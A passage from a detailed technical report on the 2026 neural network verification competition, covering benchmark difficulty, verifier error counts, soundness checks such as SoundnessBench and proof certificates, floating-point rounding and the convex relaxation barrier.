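| Ten (median) | 9.2 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 46.4 |
| Five (range) | 12.3–26.3 | 34.9–36.3 | 41.7–58.7 | 49.3–62.5 |
| Three | 1,102; 1,051; 1,103 | 1,059; none; none | none | none |

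Each verifier took almost the same time on each of the first ten instances, which suggests that propagating bounds through the network once was enough, with little or no branching. All four verifiers also proved the next five in about a minute or less. These 15 properties are therefore easy, and the verifiers probably spend most of the time moving the network's 138 million weights through memory.

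Only alpha-beta-CROWN proved all of the last three instances, which are probably the ones in which the most inputs vary. It took about 18 minutes on each. The time limits add up to six hours, an average of 20 minutes per instance. If the limits are equal, alpha-beta-CROWN finished each of the three with between one and a half and two and a half minutes to spare. A slightly shorter limit would have reduced its total from 18 proved instances to 15, the same as PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

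The 18 proofs show that the leading verifiers can load and bound a network with 138 million parameters on one GPU. The strength of the three slow proofs depends on the radius, because a proof that covers all 150,528 values is much weaker if each value can change by a thousandth of a brightness step than if each can change by a whole step. Each proof also applies to only one photograph.

### How much a simple verifier can settle

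Kaulen's baseline, SuperSimple, which never branches, offers another way to measure difficulty. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, about half as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but the breakdown by benchmark is very uneven:

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | alpha-beta-CROWN: proofs | alpha-beta-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
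| MalBeWare | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 | 29 |
| CORA | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 | 127 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 53 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 662 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 0 | 33 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 35 | 139 | 38 |

More than half of SuperSimple's total comes from safeNLP, whose networks have 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple settled 32% of the instances and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 91%. So about a third of these instances need no branching, and the advanced methods settle most of the rest.

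One of Kaulen's aims was to find benchmarks so easy that they don't distinguish between good verifiers. MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, is one, since SuperSimple settled all but one of its instances. CORA comes close to being another, since SuperSimple came within five instances of the winner and also couldn't settle the 28 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN left open. CORA's proposers set a short time limit, about 30 seconds per instance, to reward fast verification.

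SuperSimple's count probably understates what simple methods can do. It settled nothing on eight benchmarks, including Collins RUL CNN, where seven other verifiers settled every instance. This is more likely because it couldn't run the networks than because the instances were difficult. SuperSimple also ran on the machine without a GPU. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved a few of the TinyImageNet properties in less than a second, so those proofs can hardly have needed much branching, and SuperSimple might have managed some of them on faster hardware.

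Alpha-beta-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Any further improvement on those 13 would show only in its running times, which earn no points.

### How proposers choose the difficulty

The zeros for CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet in SuperSimple's column mostly result from the alpha-beta-CROWN team's filter, which removed every image that CROWN could verify. In the 2022 measurements, the medium CIFAR-100 network classifies about 546 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 142 of these, and CROWN proves 291 of the remaining 404, so the benchmark draws its provable instances from the other 113.

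These numbers allow an estimate of how alpha-beta-CROWN would do without the filter. In 2026 it proved 76% of the CIFAR100 instances that had no known counterexample. If it also proved 76% of the 113 hard images, or 86, its total would be 377 of the 404, about 93%. The estimate is rough because it combines two networks and two sets of images, but it suggests that the benchmark considerably understates how well the verifier does on ordinary images from the same network.

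Challenging Certified Training has a similar effect. In Kaulen's full run, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or 5%. About 39% of the images are trivial instances because the networks misclassify them, and alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on about 8% of the rest. Kaulen then sampled ten instances per network: two that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark. The competition also had a shorter average time limit of six minutes. These choices mainly explain the 63.3% in the first table.

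Other proposers adjust the property itself. Oval21, a benchmark of small image classifiers that the competition used in 2021 and 2022, has a separate radius for each image. Its proposers searched for the largest radius at which an attack fails and the smallest at which simple bounds fail to give a proof. They set the radius two thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger, so every property was too hard for simple bounds and had no easy counterexample. For ml4acopf, the power grid benchmark, the proposers tuned the perturbation size and the allowed violation until a simple attack no longer succeeded.

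The way proposers select instances can hide progress. If they choose new instances that are slightly too hard for current methods, the share of instances solved may stay the same while the verifiers improve. Selection can also make a verifier look better than it is, because dropping instances that no verifier can solve removes failures from the count.

### Have the networks grown?

The largest network in the competition did not change between 2022 and 2026. In the first edition, in 2020, SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, contributed three fully connected networks that recognize handwritten digits (SAIL, 2020). The largest of the three had six layers of 256 ReLUs, or about 1,500 neurons. Other networks in that edition were convolutional and larger. The competition added its largest network, VGGNet16, in 2022. It has 13.6 million neurons. The next largest networks, in the cGAN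 and TLL benchmarks, are about half its size and have five inputs or fewer.

Some benchmarks have become smaller or been dropped. When the alpha-beta-CROWN team revived its CIFAR-100 networks in 2024, it kept the medium and large ones but dropped "super", which had the most parameters of the four. Carvana UNet, a 2022 benchmark whose networks mark the pixels that belong to a car, is not among the 2026 benchmarks.

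The reported parameter counts for CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet also fell, probably because they were counted differently. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists 10.1 million parameters for the medium CIFAR100 network, 15.2 million for the large one and 14.4 million for TinyImageNet. The 2026 figures are 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million, each about a quarter of the older figure. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the older table may have listed bytes instead of parameters.

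The variety of networks has clearly increased. The 2022 edition scored 12 benchmarks, mostly image classifiers and small fully connected networks built from ReLUs. The 2026 edition scored 30 benchmarks with 553 networks across two tracks. The newer networks include vision transformers, image generators, an object detector, sentence classifiers and controllers combined with a model of the system they control. Some of the new properties compare two networks or two runs of the same one. In a benchmark that tests whether two ACAS Xu networks behave alike, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 properties and refuted the other four.

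The 2026 benchmark with the most inputs, 1.2 million, is an extended-track benchmark from Collins Aerospace. Four verifiers settled all six of its instances, in every case by finding a counterexample. The results show that attacks work on inputs of that size, but not whether verifiers can prove properties for them.

### The same benchmarks over the years

The total number of settled instances says little about progress. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 950 in 2022 and 3,164 in 2026, but there were many more instances to settle in 2026, and safeNLP alone added 1,080. Benchmarks that return each year are more informative, provided that they stay the same. Most have changed:

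| Benchmark | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 instances, 116 seconds each, unscored | the same instances and limit, scored |
| VGGNet16 | up to about 95,000 inputs vary | up to 150,528 inputs vary |
| CIFAR100 | four networks, 74 images, 200 to 300 seconds each | two networks, 200 images, 100 seconds each |
| TinyImageNet | 24 images, 200 seconds each | 200 images, 100 seconds each |

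The 2022 and 2026 VGGNet16 benchmarks use the same network with different properties. In 2022 Bak left out properties that vary the whole image because the public program for reading property files could not handle them. The 2026 set therefore contains harder instances, so a verifier that solved the same share in both years would have improved.

The shorter time limit makes the later CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet instances harder. But about 18% of the later CIFAR100 instances have a known counterexample and are easy to settle, while the 2022 set excluded every such image.

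Hardware differences are less of a problem when comparing results from 2022 onward. The g5.8xlarge, which alpha-beta-CROWN used in 2026, was already available in 2022, and Kaulen and colleagues list the same three machines for 2025. The six-hour cap per benchmark has not changed either. But a team can switch machines, as PyRAT's did in 2026 when it moved to a GPU, and the improvement in its results then reflects both the new hardware and changes to the tool.

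ACAS Xu is the only one of the four benchmarks that has kept the same instances throughout, and verifiers have improved greatly on it since 2017. Reluplex needed about eleven minutes per network for property 3 alone. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first 14 in the published list. Faster hardware cannot be the main reason, because Nnenum ran on the machine without a GPU and proved the same 139 properties as the three leaders, although it missed some counterexamples. ACAS Xu is now too easy to measure further progress by the leading verifiers.

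General verifiers can now also handle TLL networks, which once seemed to need a specialised one. In 2022, FastBATLLNN, which works only on this architecture, had the top score and settled 32 instances. In 2026 there were again 32 instances, and four general verifiers settled all of them with sound methods or valid counterexamples. SobolBox also gave 32 correct answers, but its unsat verdicts are not proofs. The properties are not identical from year to year, so the comparison is inexact.

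Progress on the harder image classifiers has been slower. The best evidence comes from the papers on alpha-beta-CROWN's methods, because each compares several methods on the same instances. On CIFAR100, CROWN proves none of the properties that pass the filter, while Beta-CROWN proved 119 of at most 168. Over the next four years, methods up to Clip-and-Verify proved about 12 of the remaining properties (at most 49). Most of the gain over CROWN therefore came from methods that existed by 2021.

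The 2026 competition results are consistent with this. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127 properties on CIFAR100 and 139 on TinyImageNet, slightly fewer than the 131 and 144 reported in the Clip-and-Verify paper. The images were probably different, so the lower counts don't necessarily mean that the verifier got worse.

A moderately longer time limit would probably not help much on these networks. Vibecheck's 139 proofs on TinyImageNet each took less than 40 seconds of the 100 allowed. The verifier had another minute available for each of the 22 instances it left open, but proved none of them. A longer limit might help more on VGGNet16, where three of the 18 proofs needed almost all the time allowed.

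ViT has been in the competition since 2023. Its proposers also removed the images that a method like CROWN could verify, so the 123 proofs in 2026 measure what optimised slopes and branching add to simple bounds. Alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 instances unsettled, more than on any other benchmark.

To measure the field's progress better, the organisers ran an unscored benchmark in 2022, Cifar2020, which combined two networks from the first edition with a larger one. In their report that year, they proposed scored benchmarks for the same purpose, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2026. Such benchmarks need fixed instances, but the competition draws new ones each year to limit tuning.

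Rerunning old programs would avoid this conflict. Someone could run the published 2022 version of alpha-beta-CROWN on the 2026 instances with the same machine and limits. Any difference from the 2026 result would come from the software and its settings.

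## Can the verifiers' answers be trusted?

Counts of settled instances measure progress only if the verdicts are correct. A sat verdict comes with a counterexample, so the organisers can check it by running the network on that input and seeing whether the output violates the property. The verifier may have bounded millions of cases to reach an unsat verdict, but it discards them and returns only the verdict, which leaves the organisers no evidence to check.

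In practice, the main check on an unsat verdict is a counterexample from another verifier. This check fails when one verifier can solve instances that the others can't. For two of the 18 VGGNet16 properties, only alpha-beta-CROWN has produced a proof, and no verifier has found a counterexample. If a bug affected those proofs, the results would not show it.

Some credited unsat verdicts are not proofs. SobolBox's unsat verdicts are estimates, and NNV and its successor n2v both include statistical methods. The result tables do not distinguish these verdicts from proofs.

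### Wrong answers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues count wrong results and missing counterexamples together. These are the totals for the regular track:

| Verifier | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), MalBeWare (2), ACAS Xu (1), Cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
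| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five verifiers, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, have no recorded errors. That means only that nobody refuted their proofs and that their counterexamples passed the check.

The error totals combine false proofs, which could lead an engineer to trust an unsafe network, with correct sat verdicts that came with garbled counterexamples, which are only a nuisance. Most of Agate's 955 errors were probably of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which he has since fixed. The results on the TLL benchmark, for example, fit this explanation, because Agate's 12 errors there fall on exactly the 12 instances for which other verifiers found valid counterexamples. But Agate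 also made 15 errors on the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved all but seven of the properties. If those proofs are right, at least eight of Agate's errors there were sat verdicts on properties that are true.

No other developer gives a cause in the report, but the safeNLP results narrow down the possible causes of NeuralSAT's errors a little. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418 safeNLP properties and refuted the other 662. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390, so at most 28 of its 86 errors were on true properties. At least 58 were on false ones, where it either claimed a proof or submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

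The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples between the 2025 and 2026 editions, which may be part of the reason. NeuralSAT made only five errors in the whole regular track under the strict 2025 count, yet both reports list the same version of its code.

### ACT and the vision transformers

On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported proving all 200 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. Ladner and colleagues rank ACT first on this benchmark without explaining the gap.

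The benchmark could hardly have exposed a false proof. Its proposers removed every image for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample, using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They warn that the benchmark "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers". A program that always answered unsat would also have scored 100. For CIFAR100, the same team kept some images with known counterexamples so that false proofs might be detected.

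There are several reasons to doubt ACT's result. It took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every ViT instance, whereas its times on the TLL benchmark ranged from about one second to more than five minutes. The ViT proposers had removed the images that a method like CROWN could easily verify, so at least some of the rest should have needed a longer search. ACT was also not strong on other image classifiers. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR100, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, and it settled no instances on TinyImageNet, although it entered that benchmark too.

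ACT's errors on Dist Shift, a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, are another warning sign. Of the 72 properties, 64 hold and eight have counterexamples. ACT proved the 64, correctly refuted one of the eight and made errors on the other seven. It may have submitted invalid counterexamples for those seven, or it may have declared them proved, which would bring its total to 71 of the 72 properties.

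There is also a precedent. Marabou reported every property proved on the 2023 version of the ViT benchmark, and the result later turned out to be unsound, according to Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*. The fault lay in how Marabou used an external solver. (This is Xingjian Zhou, not the Duo Zhou who worked on BICCOS.)

ACT may still be right about all 200 properties, since a strong attack found no counterexample to any of them. ACT's developers say that it compares its bounds with the values from sample runs of the network, which should expose gross errors. But it is still not known whether its 200 verdicts rest on valid proofs.

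The ranking does not depend on the answer. Without ACT, alpha-beta-CROWN would have gained 38.5 points on ViT and Vibecheck 34.7:

| | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with ACT | 2344.0 | 2278.6 | 65.4 |
| Total without ACT | 2382.5 | 2313.3 | 69.2 |

ACT itself would have stayed in tenth place even with a zero on ViT.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs can give an answer that is wrong for the network as it runs, because most proofs treat arithmetic as exact and computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. At 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can no longer represent the next whole number, so adding 1 changes nothing. The order of operations then matters:

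(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. The results usually differ only in the last digits, but this difference is enough to change a label when two classes have almost equal scores.

A network can therefore satisfy a property in exact arithmetic and violate it in use. Take one input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network

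y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so y is always above 0.3, as the property requires. In 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds to 16,777,216, so y is 0 for every allowed input. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited this kind of weakness by building networks with weights chosen so that the verifier's own rounding hid part of the network's behaviour.

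Verifiers can also be wrong about ordinary trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard looked for images on which a classifier was only just robust in exact arithmetic. A complete verifier had certified the images as robust, but Jia and Rinard found altered versions that the network misclassified when run in floating-point arithmetic.

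A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited this claim to the CPU and ran the tool on a machine with a GPU. A simpler safeguard is to require a small margin, for example a lower bound above 0.0001 instead of above 0. This usually helps, but it guarantees nothing unless someone has also bounded the rounding error, which in the example above is as large as the output itself.

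### Tolerance for counterexamples

Rounding affects counterexamples too, which is why the organisers ranked the 2025 verifiers both with and without a tolerance. The choice only swapped fifth and sixth place, as Wu noted in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025), but it changed the error counts a great deal:

| Verifier | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Proofs overturned by the tolerance |
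|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, which comes from the proof counts that Kaulen and colleagues give for each set, accounts for every additional error. Each verifier's number of credited counterexamples is the same in both sets. Apparently, borderline counterexamples earned points under both rules, but they overturned proofs only under the tolerant rule. Alpha-beta-CROWN's counts did not change, so it reached the maximum score under the tolerant rule only because other verifiers lost points.

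The 433 overturned verdicts were not necessarily mistakes. A property that holds exactly can fail once the check allows a small error, so a proof could be correct for the exact property and a counterexample could also be correct within the tolerance.

For 2026 the organisers set separate rules for a counterexample's input and output. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set. To check the output, the organisers run the network on the CPU of the team's chosen machine, with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overturns any unsat verdict. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overturn an unsat verdict.

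For example, the network used to explain CROWN outputs f(x) = 1 − x when x is above 0.5, and x may not exceed 1. Suppose the property is that f always stays above −0.00005, which is true because the minimum is 0. At x = 1.0001 the output is −0.0001, which would violate the property, but the 2026 rule rejects this input because it is just outside the allowed range. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on inputs, it would have counted as a counterexample to a true property. At x = 1 the output is 0, which is 0.00005 too high to violate the property. A verifier that submits this input earns ten points for a wrong sat verdict, but a verifier that proved the property keeps its points.

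The rule thus protects proofs but sometimes rewards two contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed environment makes the check repeatable, but the check's output is also rounded, so it cannot establish what exact arithmetic would give for a borderline input.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to catch false proofs is to build problems whose answers are known beforehand. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for SAT ReLU, the benchmark based on random logical formulas. Fifty of its formulas have a solution and fifty do not. As in the NP-completeness proof, a counterexample must be a solution to the formula.

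In 2026, CORA proved all 50 true properties and found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. Its one error was on a formula that has a solution. SAT ReLU is a good test of how a verifier handles cases, but its simple networks cannot reveal bugs in how the verifier treats convolutions, pooling or attention.

SoundnessBench covers more types of network. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks cannot easily find. They started with random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. For half of the inputs, they chose a nearby point to misclassify, moving every number by at least 98% of the permitted radius. Training then pursued two conflicting goals:

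- At the planted point, the wrong class should win, but by no more than a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for attacks to find.
- Everywhere else within the radius, the network should resist attacks. The training attacked each input repeatedly and used the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds, because training only on the newest one kept undoing earlier progress.

Both techniques were needed to keep most of the planted points hidden. On four test networks with ten planted points each, an average of between 5.8 and 10 points stayed hidden when both were used. The average fell to at most 1.2 without the limit on the margin, and to zero when only the newest perturbation was used.

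Finally, they attacked the networks much harder than a verifier normally would, with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and discarded every planted point that an attack exposed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. On one network with a radius of 0.5, changing a planted point by an average of 0.00026 was enough to restore the correct answer, so the faulty regions are very thin.

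Three of the verifiers they tested declared some of these false properties proved:

| Verifier | Network type | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 10 on two networks |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 10 on the same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 10 on one network |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 on two networks |

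PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could read the vision transformers.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both used. The bug affected average pooling, which slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. If the window moved by a distance other than its own width, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its failure came from its connection to the optimiser Gurobi, but did not find the exact cause.

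The shared bug weakens the competition's usual check. If two verifiers use the same library, their agreement is little evidence that either is right. SuperSimple also relies on auto_LiRPA, so its bounds are not an independent check on alpha-beta-CROWN's.

Passing SoundnessBench is not strong evidence of soundness either, because a verifier can pass without proving anything. Alpha-beta-CROWN made no false claims about the tanh networks and vision transformers, but it also proved none of their ordinary properties.

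Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see whether the benchmark would catch them. They shrank the verifiers' bounds by a chosen fraction, and the first false proof appeared only when the bounds were 26 to 50% too narrow. When they made the verifiers drop cases at random, the first false proof appeared only when 38 to 45% of cases were dropped in each round. They present this as a success, but it also means much smaller errors would go unnoticed, probably because the bounds would still be too loose to prove anything.

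The 2026 competition used a smaller SoundnessBench, with two ReLU networks and 60 instances. Simple attacks missed its hidden counterexamples, but the best verifiers found many of them. SuperSimple, which relies on projected gradient descent, found none, while Vibecheck found 39 and alpha-beta-CROWN found 45. The organisers are considering scoring results against the known answers in future, so that a verifier would lose points for a false proof even if no other verifier found the counterexample.

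### Machine-checkable proofs

Verifiers could also support unsat verdicts with proof certificates, which are records that a separate, simpler program can check without repeating the search. For the network f = A − 2B from the explanation of alpha-beta-CROWN, and the property that f stays above −0.25, a certificate could consist of just a split on B and a slope for A in each case, 1 when B is active and 0 when B is inactive. The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs and recomputes a lower bound for each. Both bounds are 0, so the property holds. On a small problem, the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

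For a case that contains no inputs, such as A inactive and B active, the certificate lists multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction, here 0 ≥ 0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used the lemma in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* to make Marabou produce certificates. On the ACAS Xu networks, this worked in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

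Zhou and colleagues object that such a system is tied to one verifier and cannot test the others. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, addresses this by defining a common format that records the tree of active and inactive cases. Different branch-and-bound verifiers can write proofs in this format, and one checker can read them.

The computation needed to check a certificate depends mainly on the number of cases, since the checker must confirm each one. Cutting planes reduce that number and would shorten a certificate considerably, but the certificate would also have to justify every cut. Large networks require more computation too, because the checker must recompute bounds through all their layers. Success on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that checking would be practical for a network as large as VGGNet16.

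The organisers name mandatory unsat proofs as a long-term goal in both the 2025 and 2026 reports. Under such a rule, ACT would have had to submit 200 certificates for ViT, and a checker could have tested whether they were valid. The certificates would still not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the checker modelled it. The checker must also interpret the network file correctly. If it made auto_LiRPA's mistake about pooling windows, it would accept the same false proofs, although such a mistake is easier to find in a short checker than in a complete verifier.

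## Why do the methods stall on harder networks?

On harder image classifiers, verifiers often run out of time before they find a proof, which leaves nothing to certify. The bounds are too loose to prove the property directly. Splitting the problem into cases would tighten them, but it creates more cases than the machine can process. Both problems get worse as the perturbation radius and the network's depth and width grow.

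### Errors that grow with the radius

The lines that CROWN draws around an unstable ReLU allow values that the neuron cannot output. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines this relaxation error as the area between the lines and the ReLU. If the neuron's input ranges from l to u, the tightest straight-sided region around the ReLU is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is ½ · u · |l|.

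For a neuron in the first layer, l and u follow directly from the radius ε. Let c be the neuron's input for the original image and W the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The input then ranges from c − εW to c + εW, and the area is

½(ε²W² − c²).

Doubling the radius makes this at least four times as large. It also makes more neurons unstable, because a neuron becomes unstable when εW exceeds |c|. The errors add up across neurons. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that in a network with one hidden layer, the total error is at most a sum of one term per neuron, each no larger than the size of the neuron's output weight times the neuron's upper limit.

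Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They wanted to know its robust error, the share of test images for which some allowed change leads to a wrong label. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share, and proofs give an upper limit:

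| Radius | Lower limit, from counterexamples | Upper limit, exact solver with an hour per image | Upper limit, best triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

When the radius increases from 0.02 to 0.03, the share of images that the relaxation leaves undecided rises from 16% to 45%. For the exact solver, a mixed-integer program that branches, the share rises from 3% to 28%, even though the network has only 200 hidden neurons. The network was trained in the ordinary way, with nothing to make it easier to verify.

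### Errors that grow with depth

Errors in early layers also spread to later ones. Two neurons that merely copy a number show how quickly this can happen:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x lies between −1 and 1, so does the output. Fast-Lin, the older method that uses parallel lines, bounds the output between x − ½ and x + ½, which allows anything from −1.5 to 1.5. Starting from those limits, a second identical layer gives −2.25 to 2.25. Each further layer multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten layers the limits are about −58 and 58, although the network still outputs x.

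Here, setting every lower slope to 0 would give exact limits at any depth. Real networks rarely have such a perfect choice. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) compared CROWN with a linear programming (LP) solver on small ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer. The table gives the average radius that each could certify:

| Layers | CROWN | LP solver | Gain from the LP solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.227 | 12% |
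| 8 | 0.209 | 0.253 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 37% |

CROWN's choice of lines therefore loosens the bounds more in deeper networks. The LP solver took about 1 second per image with four layers and 9.5 seconds with twelve. It also uses a relaxation, so the table understates the total error.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can recover only part of the lost precision. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), no choice of lines gave a lower bound above −0.5, although the true minimum is 0. Salman's team, which included Huan Zhang, a developer of alpha-beta-CROWN, proved that a whole family of methods has a similar limit.

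The family consists of methods, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, that replace each nonlinear function separately with a convex region containing its graph. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle. Each method uses the triangle or a larger region, so its bounds can't be tighter than those from exactly solving the problem with every ReLU replaced by its triangle.

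Lagrange multipliers do not get past this limit either, though some researchers had hoped they would. The method attaches a multiplier to each of the network's equations, including the original ReLU equations, and searches for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that its best possible bound is the same optimum, even though the method does not use triangles. The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, each with its own smallest convex region.

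The theorem does not establish how low the ceiling is, so the team measured it. Their program, LP-ALL, solves linear programs to find the best upper and lower limits that triangles allow, first for every hidden neuron and then for the output. Alpha-CROWN can beat simpler LP solvers but not LP-ALL. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

This effort brought only a small improvement. On the digit classifier at radius 0.02, a fast method that fixes its lines in advance gave an upper limit of 35.1% on the robust error. LP-ALL lowered this limit to 26.4%, closing only about a third of the gap between 35.1% and the 10.2% of images with known counterexamples. At radius 0.03, it closed less than a fifth of the corresponding gap.

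A test on ten images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 gave similar results. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, attacks succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.5 to 2. Weak attacks could explain some of this gap, but not most of it on the digit classifier at radius 0.02, because the exact solver bounded the robust error there between 10.2% and 13.5%.

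### Ways past the barrier

The ceiling applies to methods that treat neurons separately and do not split the problem into cases. A verifier can get past it by using cutting planes to consider neurons jointly, or by branching to split the problem. Alpha-beta-CROWN does both.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) found a less obvious way, which still handles one neuron at a time. It draws the region around the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Take ReLU(p + q), where p and q each lie between −1 and 1. The sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle's upper line is ½(p + q + 2). At p = 1 and q = −1, this line allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. A region drawn over p and q themselves also has the constraints

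ReLU(p + q) ≤ p + 1 and ReLU(p + q) ≤ q + 1,

and the one on the right allows only 0 at that point. On a standard set of test networks, a fast algorithm using such constraints proved more than the best possible method below the barrier.

Relaxing several neurons together does not always make splitting unnecessary. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for some networks these relaxations stay inexact however much computation they use. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every function of one input that consists of straight pieces has a single-layer ReLU network for which a relaxation over several neurons is exact, but the network a verifier is given may be a different one.

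The same 2024 paper shows that the verifier can be exact again if it may rewrite the network into an equivalent one, or branch by dividing the problem into convex pieces. Stronger relaxations can therefore reduce the number of cases, but for some networks they cannot replace branching.

### The cost of each case

How many cases a verifier can get through depends on the time and memory that each one takes.

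For a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³, according to *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on proving properties of secret networks. CROWN runs a backward pass from every layer, and each pass goes through up to m layers, which gives the factor of m². At each layer, the pass multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the running time, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Convolutional layers take less computation because each neuron is connected to only a small patch of the previous layer.

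Memory also grows quickly with width. To bound n neurons in terms of n neurons in an earlier layer, CROWN needs n × n coefficients for the lower limits and as many again for the upper ones. CNN-7, the standard network in research on certified training, is a convenient example. Its first two layers each apply 64 filters to a 32 × 32 image, so each has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 neurons:

| Network | Neurons in each of the first two layers | Coefficients for the lower limits | Memory at four bytes each |
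|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |
| Wide CNN-7 | 131,072 | 17.2 billion | 69 GB |

The largest GPU in the competition has 24 GB of memory. A verifier can avoid storing the full matrix by skipping the coefficients that are always zero in a convolution, leaving out stable neurons and bounding the others in groups. Skipping zeros saves less memory in later layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image, and working in groups takes more time.

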